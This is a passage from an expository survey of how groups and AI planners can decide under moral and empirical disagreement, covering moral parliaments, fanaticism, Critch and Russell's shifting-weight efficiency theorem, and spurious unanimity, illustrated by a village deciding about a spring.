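In other cases, the representatives do better by trading. Suppose Jane is equally unsure whether creating happy people is good or creating anyone is a serious harm. One representative would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and their efforts would cancel out. Both see some value in malaria nets. If $f$, $c$ and $m$ are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the two theories value the result at

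$$10f - 10c + 3m \quad\text{and}\quad -10f + 10c + 3m.$$

The representatives each get 0 if they spend separately and 3 if they put everything into malaria nets. They need a contract for the same reason the villagers do, which is that each would rather spend their own half on their favourite cause whatever the other does.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also consider choices that a person can't divide. Instead of a share, each theory then gets a lottery ticket, with a chance of deciding equal to the person's credence in it. In their example, 10 giraffes are in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries are in another. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it but drowns those in the other. If you block neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive. You give equal credence to the view that a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's and the view that it counts only a quarter as much. Blocking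 neither shaft is worth 18 on the equal view and 9 on the unequal one, while tossing a coin between the shafts is worth 15 and 7.5. Both representatives therefore agree to block neither. The spring has the same structure, and the Channel is the option that is better than the lottery for everyone.

Without a good compromise, the representatives are left with the lottery. In another case, you have 10% credence in a theory on which you should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90% in a theory on which you shouldn't. No contract can help both representatives. You could hold the lottery, which gives pushing a 10% chance, or you could take the action with the highest chance, which is not pushing, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave the choice open. One of them finds the lottery plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

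The argument from proportionality will persuade only people who already feel that Jane should divide her money. The representatives start with proportional shares, so the scheme assumes much of what the example is meant to support. Someone could accept that credence should affect a theory's influence without accepting that a theory with 60% credence should get 60% of the money.

A theory's representative may also oppose learning more about ethics. Plant points out that every representative is certain of their own theory, so they see further study only as a way to gain or lose resources. A representative who expected to lose would vote against it, even though the person as a whole wants to find out what is right. Plant suggests adding some undecided representatives, but doesn't work out how they would bargain.

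Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objection to bundling applies here too. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should bundle whichever issues they can decide together. This rule is sensible for one person, but a village would have to agree on which issues it could decide in one meeting.

People already own things, so in one way the scheme suits them better than it suits moral theories. But it requires agreement on who owns what. The villagers could divide a shared budget into thirds, and Ana could spend her third on looking after the spirit. Dividing the right to decide about the spring would be more contentious, because Ana might say that the spring belongs to the spirit and that nobody else is entitled to a share.

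### Views with enormous stakes

Like Nash bargaining, parliaments and resource shares are meant to resist fanaticism, or domination by a very improbable view with enormous stakes. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is about to give money to save a child from malaria when a religious charity offers to use it to save a soul from eternal damnation instead. The donor thinks the religion is very unlikely to be true, but if it is, saving a soul is worth astronomically more than saving a life. If the donor adds up the value of each option, weighted by the credence in each view, a large enough value for the soul will favor the religious charity at any credence above zero.

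In a moral parliament, a religious view's delegates get votes in proportion to its credence, so claiming that souls are worth ten times as much doesn't win them more votes. If views get shares of resources, a view with one-in-a-million credence gets a millionth of the budget.

The same would be true in a village of 100 people if one of them believed that any digging at the spring would end the world. If the villagers added up scores on a common scale, that person could decide the matter alone. Under proportional chances voting, that person's vote would have a 1% chance of deciding the outcome. They could offer to give up their votes on everything else in return for more votes on the spring, but the other villagers wouldn't have to accept.

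This protection works only between delegates. If a delegate ranks actions by expected value, a tiny probability in their own world model can still dominate the ranking. If Chen thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that the Channel would release a plague and kill a billion people, Chen's score for the Channel would include an expected loss of 1,000 lives. That could make the Dam and Leave look almost equally good by comparison, and the parliament would use these scores unchanged.

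It therefore matters which doubts get their own delegates and which stay inside one delegate's calculations. Plant thinks it is reasonable to give up saving one life for certain for a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. He thinks it is a mistake to give up saving that one life to convert somebody to a religion that has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, even if, according to the religion, each saved soul is worth a billion lives. But whether souls can be damned is a question about what exists as well as what matters. Ana's belief in the spirit also involves both questions.

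Ignoring claims about stakes can also cause problems. The LessWrong discussion describes a case with only one decision to make. On one theory, option A is vastly worse than option B, while on a slightly more probable theory, A is a tiny bit better. The delegates have nothing else to trade, so A wins the vote, even though most people would want B. One participant suggested that the delegates bargain before they know which decisions will come up, so that they could trade influence over minor decisions for influence over important ones.

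Newberry and Ord accept a trade-off. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that any way of handling uncertainty must be reckless about tiny chances of huge gains, too timid about them, or inconsistent in its choices across different sets of options. Parliaments are inconsistent in this way because they can produce majority cycles.

### How much the rules leave open

Bostrom called the parliament a metaphor and said it was under-determined. In the later comment, he added that he and Ord had not defined who sets the agenda. Newberry and Ord settled on proportional chances voting, but left the choice of motions to common sense and didn't give a formal model of how the delegates bargain. They suggested that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

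They also show that other methods can be described as parliaments with suitable rules. Following your most probable theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. Adding up weighted scores is a parliament in which delegates score every option, with no bargaining or tactical voting. This second parliament is as open to fanaticism as any weighted sum, so not every parliament resists fanaticism. The resistance comes from giving each delegate a fixed number of votes.

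Newberry and Ord argue that weighted sums tend to choose extreme options and that parliaments are better at finding compromises, but this also depends on the rules. Suppose two equally probable theories each score their own favourite at 10 and the other's at 0. A weighted sum that treats the scales as equal never picks a compromise worth 4 to both, but the parliament's delegates wouldn't agree to it either, because the lottery between the two favourites is worth 5 to each of them. A compromise worth 7 to both wins under either method. For these theories, the parliament's advantage is that it doesn't need to compare their scales.

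## Efficient joint policies when people predict different things

So far the villagers have been choosing one action to take now. If they choose a policy instead, the action can depend on what they observe later, so people who predict different observations can make deals that a single decision doesn't allow. Critch and Russell compare this to a bet about trivia. Two people who disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959 may have no use for the answer, but they can bet $100 on it, and each expects to gain.

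Critch and Russell proved that an efficient policy for people with different world models has to use any bet like this that would suit everyone, even if nobody thinks of it as a bet.

### Dividing a cake

In their main example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half a cake and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the cake before dividing it.

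If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob get 20 each. But suppose it gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each of them then expects

$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 0 = 27,$$

so both prefer this policy to splitting the cake.

A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities could not follow this policy. Let Alice's weight be $r$ and Bob's be $1-r$. Whatever colour the cake is, giving it all to Alice is worth $30r$, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth $30(1-r)$.

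| Rule | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| $r$ between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| $r$ above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Colour decides | Gives the cake to whoever predicted its colour | 27 | 27 |

When $r$ is exactly 1/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, and the robot could use the colour to break the tie. But Alice would never get more than half, so she couldn't expect more than 20. The same is true of Bob when $r$ is 2/3.

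### Weights that change with the evidence

Critch and Russell's solution is to let the weights depend on how well each person's model has predicted the observations. Let $h_t$ be everything observed and done up to the choice at step $t$, as before, and let $L_i(h_t)$ be the probability that person $i$'s model gave to those observations, taking the actions as given. A policy is Pareto-efficient exactly when there are starting weights $w_i$ such that, after every history, it chooses an action or lottery $a$ that maximises

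$$\sum_i w_i\, L_i(h_t)\, E_i[U_i \mid h_t, a].$$

The last factor is person $i$'s expected utility if the group does $a$ now and follows the policy afterwards. It comes from that person's own model, updated on everything observed so far. If somebody's starting weight is zero, the policy must also break ties in their favour to be efficient. The theorem applies to any number of people, as long as they share the same actions, observations and number of steps.

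Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake is now worth 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it is worth 10 and giving it to Bob is worth 1.5. If half a cake were worth more than 27 to each of them, the robot would split it whatever the colour, and Alice and Bob would not want the bet.

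When everyone has the same beliefs, $L_i(h_t)$ is the same for everybody and has no effect on the choice. This leaves Harsanyi's weighted sum with fixed weights, which Critch and Russell derive as a special case.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof relies on the group being able to draw lots between policies at the outset and then stick to the winner. Each person's expected utility for the draw is the average of their expected utilities for the policies in it. So if we plot each policy as a point, with one person's expected utility along each axis, the points fill a shape with flat sides and no dents. An efficient policy lies on the outer edge of this shape, where we can lay a straight line (or a plane, with three people) that touches the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights. An efficient policy therefore maximises a weighted sum, with fixed weights, of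 people's expected utilities for the whole policy before anyone has observed anything.

The next step is to treat the weights as the probabilities of an imaginary biased coin, tossed secretly before the robot starts. If it lands heads, which has probability $w_1$, the world works as Alice's model describes and the robot's goal is to maximise Alice's utility. If it lands tails, the world works as Bob's model describes and the goal is to maximise Bob's utility. A policy's expected utility in this imaginary problem equals the weighted sum from the first step, so the efficient policies are those that would be best for a single decision-maker who didn't know how the coin had landed.

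That decision-maker would learn about the coin from experience. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads after some observations is proportional to $w_1$ times the probability Alice's model assigned to those observations. The best policy for a single decision-maker makes the best choice at each step, given what has happened so far. Averaging Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, weighted by the updated probabilities, gives the formula in the theorem.

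Nobody has to believe the coin is real. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) calls it a fiction that ties together "is" and "ought", in which either Alice is right about the world and her values are the ones to pursue, or Bob is right and his are. Alice and Bob can each keep their beliefs separate from their values, and the efficient policy will still behave as if each person's beliefs and values were right or wrong together. Critch speculates that someone who acted on a mixture of outlooks in this way might feel, as the weights shifted, that they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

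### A bet at the spring

Suppose the villagers agree to wait until midwinter to decide about the spring. Ana is 90% sure the water will be high by then, and Ben and Chen are each 90% sure it will be low. None of them thinks the level will affect what the Dam, the Channel or Leave would achieve. They could agree to leave the spring alone if the water is high and build the Dam if it is low. Each of them scores this policy at 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is better than the 7, 7 and 8 they would get from the Channel.

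Equal starting weights lead to the same policy. After high water, Ana's weight is nine times Ben's or Chen's, and Leave has the highest weighted sum when that ratio is above 5. After low water, her weight is one-ninth of Ben's or Chen's, and the Dam has the highest weighted sum when the ratio is below 5/7. Nash bargaining over policies also selects the bet if everyone's disagreement point is 0, because the bet's Nash product is 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, compared with 392 for the Channel.

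A milder disagreement can be worse for Ana. If she is only 70% sure of high water, and Ben and Chen are 70% sure of low water, then equal starting weights lead to the Channel when the water is high and the Dam when it is low. This policy is efficient, but Ana expects 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 from it, less than the 7 she would get from digging the Channel regardless. If her starting weight were twice as large as the others', the village would dig the Channel at either water level. Letting the weights shift makes better deals possible, but for everyone to benefit, the starting weights must share out the gains.

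### When two models predict the same things

The weights change only when people's models assign different probabilities to what they observe. Ana might attribute every change at the spring to the spirit's mood, while Ben attributes it to the water's chemistry. If both assign the same probability to every sequence of frog counts, dead birds and departing families, their relative weights will never change. The evidence will never settle their dispute about the spirit, but the village can still follow an efficient policy.

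The policy can still respond to evidence, because people revise their own scores. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 20% chance of dead birds before midwinter. Ana would take dead birds as a warning that digging would upset the spirit, and lower her score for the Channel from 7 to 2. If there were none, she would raise it to 8.25, which keeps her average at 7. Ben's and Chen's scores stay the same either way. With equal weights, the totals after dead birds are 20 for the Dam, 17 for the Channel and 10 for Leave, so the village builds the Dam, even though Ana thinks it is certain to upset the spirit. She now gains too little from the Channel to outweigh what Ben and Chen give up for it.

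Ana can also gain or lose influence over the spring for reasons unrelated to whether the spirit exists. Her grandparents' signs may predict floods well because they sum up generations of watching the weather. If Ana forecasts floods better than Ben does, her weight rises, and the policy gives the spirit's peace higher priority. Ben could prevent this by adopting her forecasts before they agree on the policy, because they would then have no difference in predictions to bet on. He wouldn't have to adopt her explanation.

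Even moderate differences in prediction add up over time. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance of a flood each year, while Ben and Chen think it is 50%, and that floods come in five of the next ten years. Compared with Ben's weight, Ana's changes by a factor of

$$\frac{0.2^5 \times 0.8^5}{0.5^{10}} \approx 0.11.$$

If they started with equal weights, her weight is now about a ninth of Ben's, and an efficient policy would favour the Dam in any choice like the original one.

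### Markets that work the same way

Economists had found the same pattern in markets before Critch and Russell wrote about robots. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) study traders who can buy securities that pay out only if a particular event happens. In their simplest case, the traders are equally patient and have utilities that rise with the logarithm of what they consume. After each event, the ratio between two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they had given that event. Blume and Easley conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner" because prices average the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, and so change just as one person's predictions would under Bayes' rule.

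A trader with correct beliefs ends up with almost all the wealth in this market. If no trader has correct beliefs, the wealth goes to the one whose beliefs are closest to the truth, and prices stay wrong.

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley show that a person's long-run survival in any efficient allocation depends entirely on beliefs and discount factors, which measure how much people value the future compared with the present. A patient trader can therefore outlast a better-informed one. If floods actually come in half of all years and another trader forecasts this correctly, Ana, with her 20% forecast, will eventually be left with almost nothing unless her discount factor is at least 1.25 times the other trader's. She would meet this condition if, for example, she valued next year's consumption at 95% of this year's and the other trader valued it at less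 than 76%.

The market traders can always divide what they have, so someone who predicts badly loses wealth gradually. The villagers have only three actions, so Ana's weight could fall a long way without changing the decision and then, after one more surprise, drop below the point where the Dam wins.

### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small program that uses a policy of this kind to control a robot on a grid representing a frozen lake. One of the robot's two owners wants it to reach goal 1 and believes its moves always work. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes it has a 20% chance of slipping on each move and ending up somewhere else.

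The program solves the imaginary coin problem from the proof. It uses a standard planning method that works out good actions for a sample of 331 possible beliefs, including beliefs about which owner's model is right.

The researchers first ran the robot in a world where moves always worked. It set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned towards goal 1. The probability of those eight successes was 1 under the first owner's model and 0.8 to the power of 8, or about 0.17, under the second owner's. The first owner's relative weight had therefore grown about sixfold.

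The robot then ran in the slippery world, where it slipped on its first move. The first owner's model had ruled this out, so that owner's weight fell to zero and could never recover. Certainty about observations is therefore dangerous under this scheme. Ana can safely be certain that a Dam would disturb the spirit, because nobody will observe whether it did. But if she were certain that dead birds would appear within a year of building one, and none did, her weight would fall to zero permanently.

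The experiment shows that the method works on a small problem, but the program had both owners' models from the start and could always see where the robot was. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, pointed out that this is planning rather than reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards it receives.

### What people must settle beforehand

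The theorem assumes that everyone knows what everyone else believes and that they still disagree. This is demanding, because another person's disagreement is often evidence. If Alice learns that Bob is 90% sure the cake is green, she should consider that he may have seen it. Critch suggests that people might trade information for influence, with Alice accepting a smaller starting weight if Bob tells her what he has seen. He also considers asking each person how they would change their beliefs in response to the other's, then looking for a pair of beliefs that neither would change. There may be several such pairs, though, and it isn't clear how to choose between them.

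Stating the beliefs precisely enough is another problem. Two of the NIPS reviewers doubted that people could do this in practice, and one suggested using methods that allow for imprecise probabilities. Ana may be able to say that high water is likely without having a probability for every sequence of floods over the next ten years, which is what the formula needs. (She may also have reasons to misstate her beliefs.)

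The starting weights have to be chosen some other way. Critch acknowledges that it is efficient to give Alice the cake whatever colour it is, but Bob has no reason to agree to that. An efficient policy can also leave someone with less than they would get without a deal. Even a good choice of weights may not pick out one policy, because several can tie for the highest weighted sum while dividing the gains very differently. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a later forum post, treats shifts in weight as a kind of payment between the parties. It suggests that they bargain from a baseline of what each would get without a deal, instead of maximising a weighted sum. The villagers could do this by using the Nash solution to choose among policies, as in the midwinter bet.

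Another reviewer argued that people often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that unfairly favours someone else. Alice and Bob's bet treats them equally before the robot sees the cake, but one will end up with nothing.

The loser of the bet also has to keep to the policy. Once Bob sees that the cake is red, he expects 0 and would much rather split it. Alice can't offer him anything without making herself worse off, because giving her the whole cake is still efficient. In the frozen lake experiment, Desai and colleagues tracked the losing owner's expectations by running 100 simulations from each point on the robot's path. When the owner of goal 2 lost, they stayed optimistic until the robot turned away, when their expectations fell sharply. Desai and colleagues note that owners in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

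The village would have the same difficulty if the water was high at midwinter. Ben and Chen, two of the three villagers, would both want the Dam, and only their promise would stop them. Somebody might also interfere with the result, for example by blocking the stream to raise the water. Critch and Russell's model leaves out this sort of continuing control, which they say needs separate study.

### Should good predictors have more say?

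It may seem odd that someone who predicts floods well should get more influence over whether the village protects a spirit, a wetland or its families. Forecasting skill doesn't make a person's values better, and it may depend on whether they can afford instruments or have time to watch the spring. The weights would therefore be hard to defend as a reward for being right.

But the theorem doesn't depend on predictors deserving anything. Before the observation, each person trades influence in futures they consider unlikely for influence in futures they consider likely. Ana accepts the Dam if the water is low because she doesn't expect it to be low. If the village insisted on fixed weights, it would refuse a deal that all three villagers wanted.

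The alternative is to let evidence change the group's beliefs while the weights on people's values stay fixed. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, asks when a group can act like a single rational person, who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. The group has to respect unanimous preferences only when its members share the same beliefs. With three or more possible states of the world, and a condition that rules out sudden jumps, Dietrich proves that the group must add up its members' utilities with fixed weights. Its probability for each state must be proportional to

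$$p_1(s)^{b_1} \times p_2(s)^{b_2} \times \dots \times p_n(s)^{b_n},$$

where the powers $b_i$ are fixed and add up to 1.

If we apply this rule to the cake with equal weights, red and green each get a probability of one half. Splitting the cake gives a total utility of 40 and giving it all to one person gives 30, so the robot always splits it. Alice and Bob get 20 each, although both would have chosen the bet. One argument for overruling them is that, whatever the true chance of a red cake, at least one of them is wrong to expect more than 20 from betting.

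Two other proposals separate values from beliefs more completely. Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, requires a planner to respect unanimous preferences only if they remain stable in the long run as people learn more. Pivato and Tchouante Ngamo (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, require this only for choices that depend on events whose probabilities everyone nearly agrees about. In both cases the planner must add up people's utilities. The 2022 condition barely restricts the planner's beliefs, so the group could rely on its best forecasters without giving their values extra weight.

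These approaches would suit Alice and Bob better than the villagers. Dietrich's rule combines probabilities for a common list of states, but the villagers don't have such a list. Critch and Russell's policy doesn't need a common list because it never merges the models.

The strongest argument for letting the weights shift is that everyone affected agreed to it in advance. That might be true of a bet about this winter's water, if Ana understood the bet and was free to refuse it. It is much less likely to be true of a policy that runs for generations, because if Ana lost, her grandchildren would have to live with the result of a bet they never agreed to.

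## Agreement on an action for conflicting reasons

All three villagers wanted the midwinter bet, but only because Ana expected high water while Ben and Chen expected low water. This is spurious unanimity, or agreement on an action for conflicting reasons. Some economists think such an agreement gives a group no reason to act, but some legal and political thinkers consider it an achievement when people agree on what to do without agreeing on why.

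### A bridge and a duel

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a poor country that could have a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. One group of its people expects the bridge to bring in so many goods, people and techniques that the old way of life will disappear, and they hope it does. Everyone else values the old way of life and expects the bridge only to make it a little more convenient, because they think the country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses. An international organisation will build the bridge if the people agree, and they do. Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't base its case for the bridge on their agreement.

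He also gives a formal version with two people. Action $a$ leads to outcome $c$ if some event $E$ happens and to outcome $c'$ if it doesn't, while action $b$ does the reverse. The amount by which person $i$ prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\big(2P_i(E)-1\big)\times\big(U_i(c)-U_i(c')\big).$$

Suppose one person thinks $E$ is more likely than not and prefers $c$ to $c'$. Both brackets are positive, so this person prefers $a$. If a second person thinks $E$ is unlikely and prefers $c'$ to $c$, both brackets are negative, but their product is still positive, so the second person also prefers $a$. They agree on the action because their disagreement about the facts offsets their disagreement about what is good.

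Agreement for conflicting reasons is common in Savage's theory, where events can be divided as finely as we like. Mongin shows that if two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they agree for conflicting reasons on infinitely many choices.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses the example of two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, although either can still back down. Each scores winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5. A man who gives himself a probability $p$ of winning will want to fight if $p - 5(1-p)$ is above 0, or equivalently if $p$ is above 5/6. Both men are at least 85% sure of winning, so both want to fight. They can't both be right, and if they had similar beliefs there would be no duel.

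### Why an observer might ignore the agreement

Harsanyi's theorem required the social observer to respect unanimous preferences, which economists call the Pareto principle. Mongin's argument against applying it to the bridge has three premises:

- The observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another.
- People's preferences are not reasons in themselves.
- The observer may use only people's preferences and their reasons for them.

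The observer therefore has to rely on people's reasons. In the bridge case, these reasons conflict, and the third premise rules out the further principle the observer would need to choose between them. The agreement doesn't commit the observer to supporting or opposing the bridge.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Preferences can be a poor guide to welfare. Mongin points out that someone can prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for them, and that people who want a bridge may not have considered how it will redirect trade. But someone could reply that people's wishes deserve respect for their own sake, especially when they are deciding about their own country. Mongin addresses part of this reply by separating the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the principle that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people. He thinks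 spurious agreement is probably a problem for democracy too, but doesn't call democracy into question. The villagers are deciding for themselves, so his argument has less force against them than against an outside observer.

Mongin also applies the argument when nobody disagrees about the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. The "cynics" want only the first effect and the "sentimentalists" only the second, but each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other, so both support the bridge. Mongin says the observer still has no reason to endorse it. This is harder to accept, because nobody is mistaken and everyone will get what they expect.

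*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) treats disagreements about facts differently from disagreements about tastes. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, they both gain when she gives him a banana for an apple. If Ann thinks the price of oil will probably be above $100 in a year and Bill thinks it probably won't, they can each expect to gain by betting a dollar on it. The same equations describe the trade and the bet, but Ann's and Bill's probabilities can't both be right, and tastes can't be wrong.

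### Why a group with one set of beliefs must ignore someone

A group that wants to act like a single rational person can't respect every unanimous preference. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group that forms its beliefs from its members' beliefs and its values from its members' values, then maximises expected utility. They proved that if the group adopts any belief its members share and always makes Pareto-efficient choices, one member must dictate the group's beliefs.

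In 1995 Mongin proved a similar result for a group that meets Savage's conditions for rational choice. If the group must share every strict preference that all its members have, one member dictates either the group's probabilities or its utilities. If the group must also side with anyone who has a preference when nobody else objects, it can't have consistent preferences. Both results assume that the members differ in their beliefs and their values.

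For example, suppose the village could give Ana a goat at midwinter, either only if the water is high or only if it is low, and nobody else minds which. Ana expects high water, so she prefers the first offer. If the group sides with her, it must consider high water more likely than low water. Now suppose the goat is for Ben, who expects low water. If the group sides with him, it must consider low water more likely. It can't believe both, and it can avoid the contradiction only by placing no value on whether one of them gets a goat, which means ignoring that person.

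Action-based schemes avoid the problem because they don't need a group belief. Ana and Ben each judge the offers by their own forecasts, so the village can promise Ana a goat if the water is high and Ben a goat if it is low. The drawback is that the village no longer acts as if it had a single view of the weather. According to Mongin, most writers would rather keep the group rational in this sense and give up the Pareto principle. Critch and Russell instead give up this kind of rationality and keep the Pareto principle by using shifting weights, so their scheme follows even spurious agreements.

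### Respecting only some agreements

Economists have looked for a weaker Pareto principle that excludes the duel but keeps the agreements that seem sound. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the principle only to options for which everyone gives the same probability to each outcome. They prove that the group's utilities must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of its members' probabilities. If the two duellists count equally, the duel has a total value of 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins, so the group prefers no duel whatever probabilities it uses.

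Mongin considers applying the principle only when people agree about both probabilities and values, but rejects even this, because people may have reached the same judgment from different evidence.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler suggest a principle that allows people to disagree about probabilities. One option no-betting-Pareto dominates another if everyone affected prefers it and there is a single belief, not necessarily held by any of them, under which they would all still prefer it. For example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose a $1 million investment if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30% but is willing to put up the $1 million for half of the profit, because he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Agnes would still want the deal if she shared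 his forecast, so the deal passes the test.

The duel fails because no single belief gives both men more than a 5/6 chance of winning. The midwinter bet also fails if the alternative is digging the Channel. Ana scores the Channel at 7, so she would prefer the bet only if the chance of high water were above 70%, while Ben would prefer it only if that chance were below 30%.

We can run this test without knowing what anyone believes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that some single belief would make everyone prefer a proposal exactly when, however we weight the people affected, the proposal raises their weighted total in at least one state of the world. If we count Ana and Ben equally and give Chen no weight, the midwinter bet gives them a total of 10 points at either water level and the Channel gives them 14, so the bet fails whatever their forecasts are. The paper suggests that a regulator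 could use the test for large financial trades, such as one between a pension fund and an investment bank. The firms would have to present a single belief under which neither loses.

### When people are unsure of the probabilities

Many people have only a rough idea of how likely something is, so their estimates can overlap even when they differ. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, study people who consider a range of probabilities plausible and clearly prefer an option only if it is better across the whole range. In their example, the French government thinks the chance of 4°C of warming under a certain climate policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. A European planner who respects all their clear shared preferences must use probabilities between 40% and 50%, the overlap of the two ranges. If the French range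 were 10% to 30%, there would be no overlap, and the planner would have to ignore one of the governments.

Danan and colleagues' solution is to respect unanimity only when everyone values the possible outcomes in the same way. The planner could then use any probability between 10% and 60%, with either French range. At the spring, this rule would cover a choice between two contractors if all the villagers wanted the same trench for the least money, but not the choice between the Dam, the Channel and Leave.

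Overlapping ranges may not be enough if people find some probabilities more plausible than others. Nakamura (2026) proves in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* that the planner has to ignore someone unless there is a belief that everyone finds most plausible. If the French government's best guess were 45% and the British government's were 46%, the planner would have to ignore one of them, however similar their views were otherwise.

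People can reach a spurious agreement even when they consider exactly the same beliefs plausible. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians, Ann and Bob, both think that the probability of some event is between 20% and 80%. A reform would give Ann 30 if the event happened and −70 if it didn't, and would do the reverse for Bob. The status quo is worth 0 to each of them. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann is thinking of the 80% end, where she would gain 10 on average, and Bob is thinking of the 20% end, where he would gain 10 on average. If society must share their doubt, it can't prefer the status quo either, although the reform would leave them 40 worse off in total whether or not the event happened.

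Kurata and Nakamura also avoid the problem by respecting such agreements only where people value the outcomes in the same way. They consider a further test, in which each person judges the options using everyone else's beliefs as well as their own. Society respects the agreement if it still holds under all of those beliefs. The agreement to duel would fail this test, because each man would also have to judge the duel as if his opponent were right about who would win.

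### Why these tests are hard to use at the spring

The tests assume that everyone uses the same list of possible states of the world. Ben can't judge the Channel using Ana's beliefs about the spirit, because his model doesn't include a spirit.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler acknowledge that the result of the no-betting test depends on which states are listed. In one of their examples, Abigail and Bart can each exchange 2 units of income for a share in a joint investment. The investment pays 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in one state, and the reverse in another. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart is certain of the second, so both want to invest. With only these two states, the investment fails the test. If we add a third state in which it pays them 4 each, it passes, because both would want it if all three states were equally likely. It passes even though neither thinks the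 third state is possible. Anyone could rescue a bad proposal in this way, by adding a state in which it benefits everyone enormously.

The villagers don't share a list, and if a planner combined their separate lists into one, any action that all three preferred would pass the test. The planner could build a single belief from Ana's probabilities for the spirit, Ben's for the wetland and Chen's for the families, and everyone's scores would be the same under it as under their own beliefs. The test is still useful when people disagree about something they can all observe, such as the water level in the midwinter bet.

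The villagers' scores don't show whether they disagree in this way. All three prefer the Channel to a coin toss between the Dam and Leave. Suppose Ana gives the Channel a 7 because she expects it to carry only a trickle, leaving the spirit's pool almost untouched, while Ben gives it a 7 because he expects it to send the wetland plenty of water. They can't both be right about the flow, so their agreement is spurious. If Ana instead thought the spirit liked moving water, she could expect a strong flow, as Ben does, and still give the Channel a 7. An action-based scheme would receive the same nine numbers in both cases. To tell the cases apart, somebody would have to ask Ana and Ben how much water they expected.

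### Agreement as an achievement

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks people are often right to agree on an action without agreeing on the reasons for it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he calls the result an incompletely theorized agreement. People agree on an outcome, and usually on a narrow explanation for it, but not on the deeper principles behind it. For example, some people may want to protect endangered species because they think we have obligations to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because some species might provide medicines.

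Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that such agreements suit judges, who have to decide many cases quickly alongside colleagues with different moral views. Judges can agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense and that a particular driver broke it without sharing a theory of punishment. The agreements also help people live together by letting them avoid attacking one another's deepest commitments when a case doesn't require it. He adds that when people disagree about an abstract question, they can move to a more specific one. The parties to the dispute over Karutahi's lair did something like this when they settled on a rock fill.

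The philosopher John Rawls called a related idea an overlapping consensus. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal theory, explains that Rawls thought citizens with different religious and moral beliefs could agree on the basic principles of a just constitution, each for their own reasons. Catholics might accept the principles because of their natural law tradition, while secular humanists might accept similar ones on other grounds. Sunstein says that Rawls was more interested in people who agree on abstract principles but disagree about particular cases, while he himself is concerned with people who can agree on cases despite disagreeing on principles. The villagers are closer to Sunstein's judges, because they need to agree about one spring.

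### When the two views conflict

Mongin's objection and Sunstein's praise often apply to different agreements. People have different reasons for protecting endangered species, but those reasons could all be true, and they all support the same policy. The two groups' reasons for wanting the bridge can't all be true. Mongin calls unanimity spurious whenever people don't share their reasons, which would include both cases, but his argument depends on the reasons conflicting. In the original spring example, Ana thinks the Channel will probably keep the spirit at peace and Ben thinks it will probably keep the wetland healthy, and these claims could both be true.

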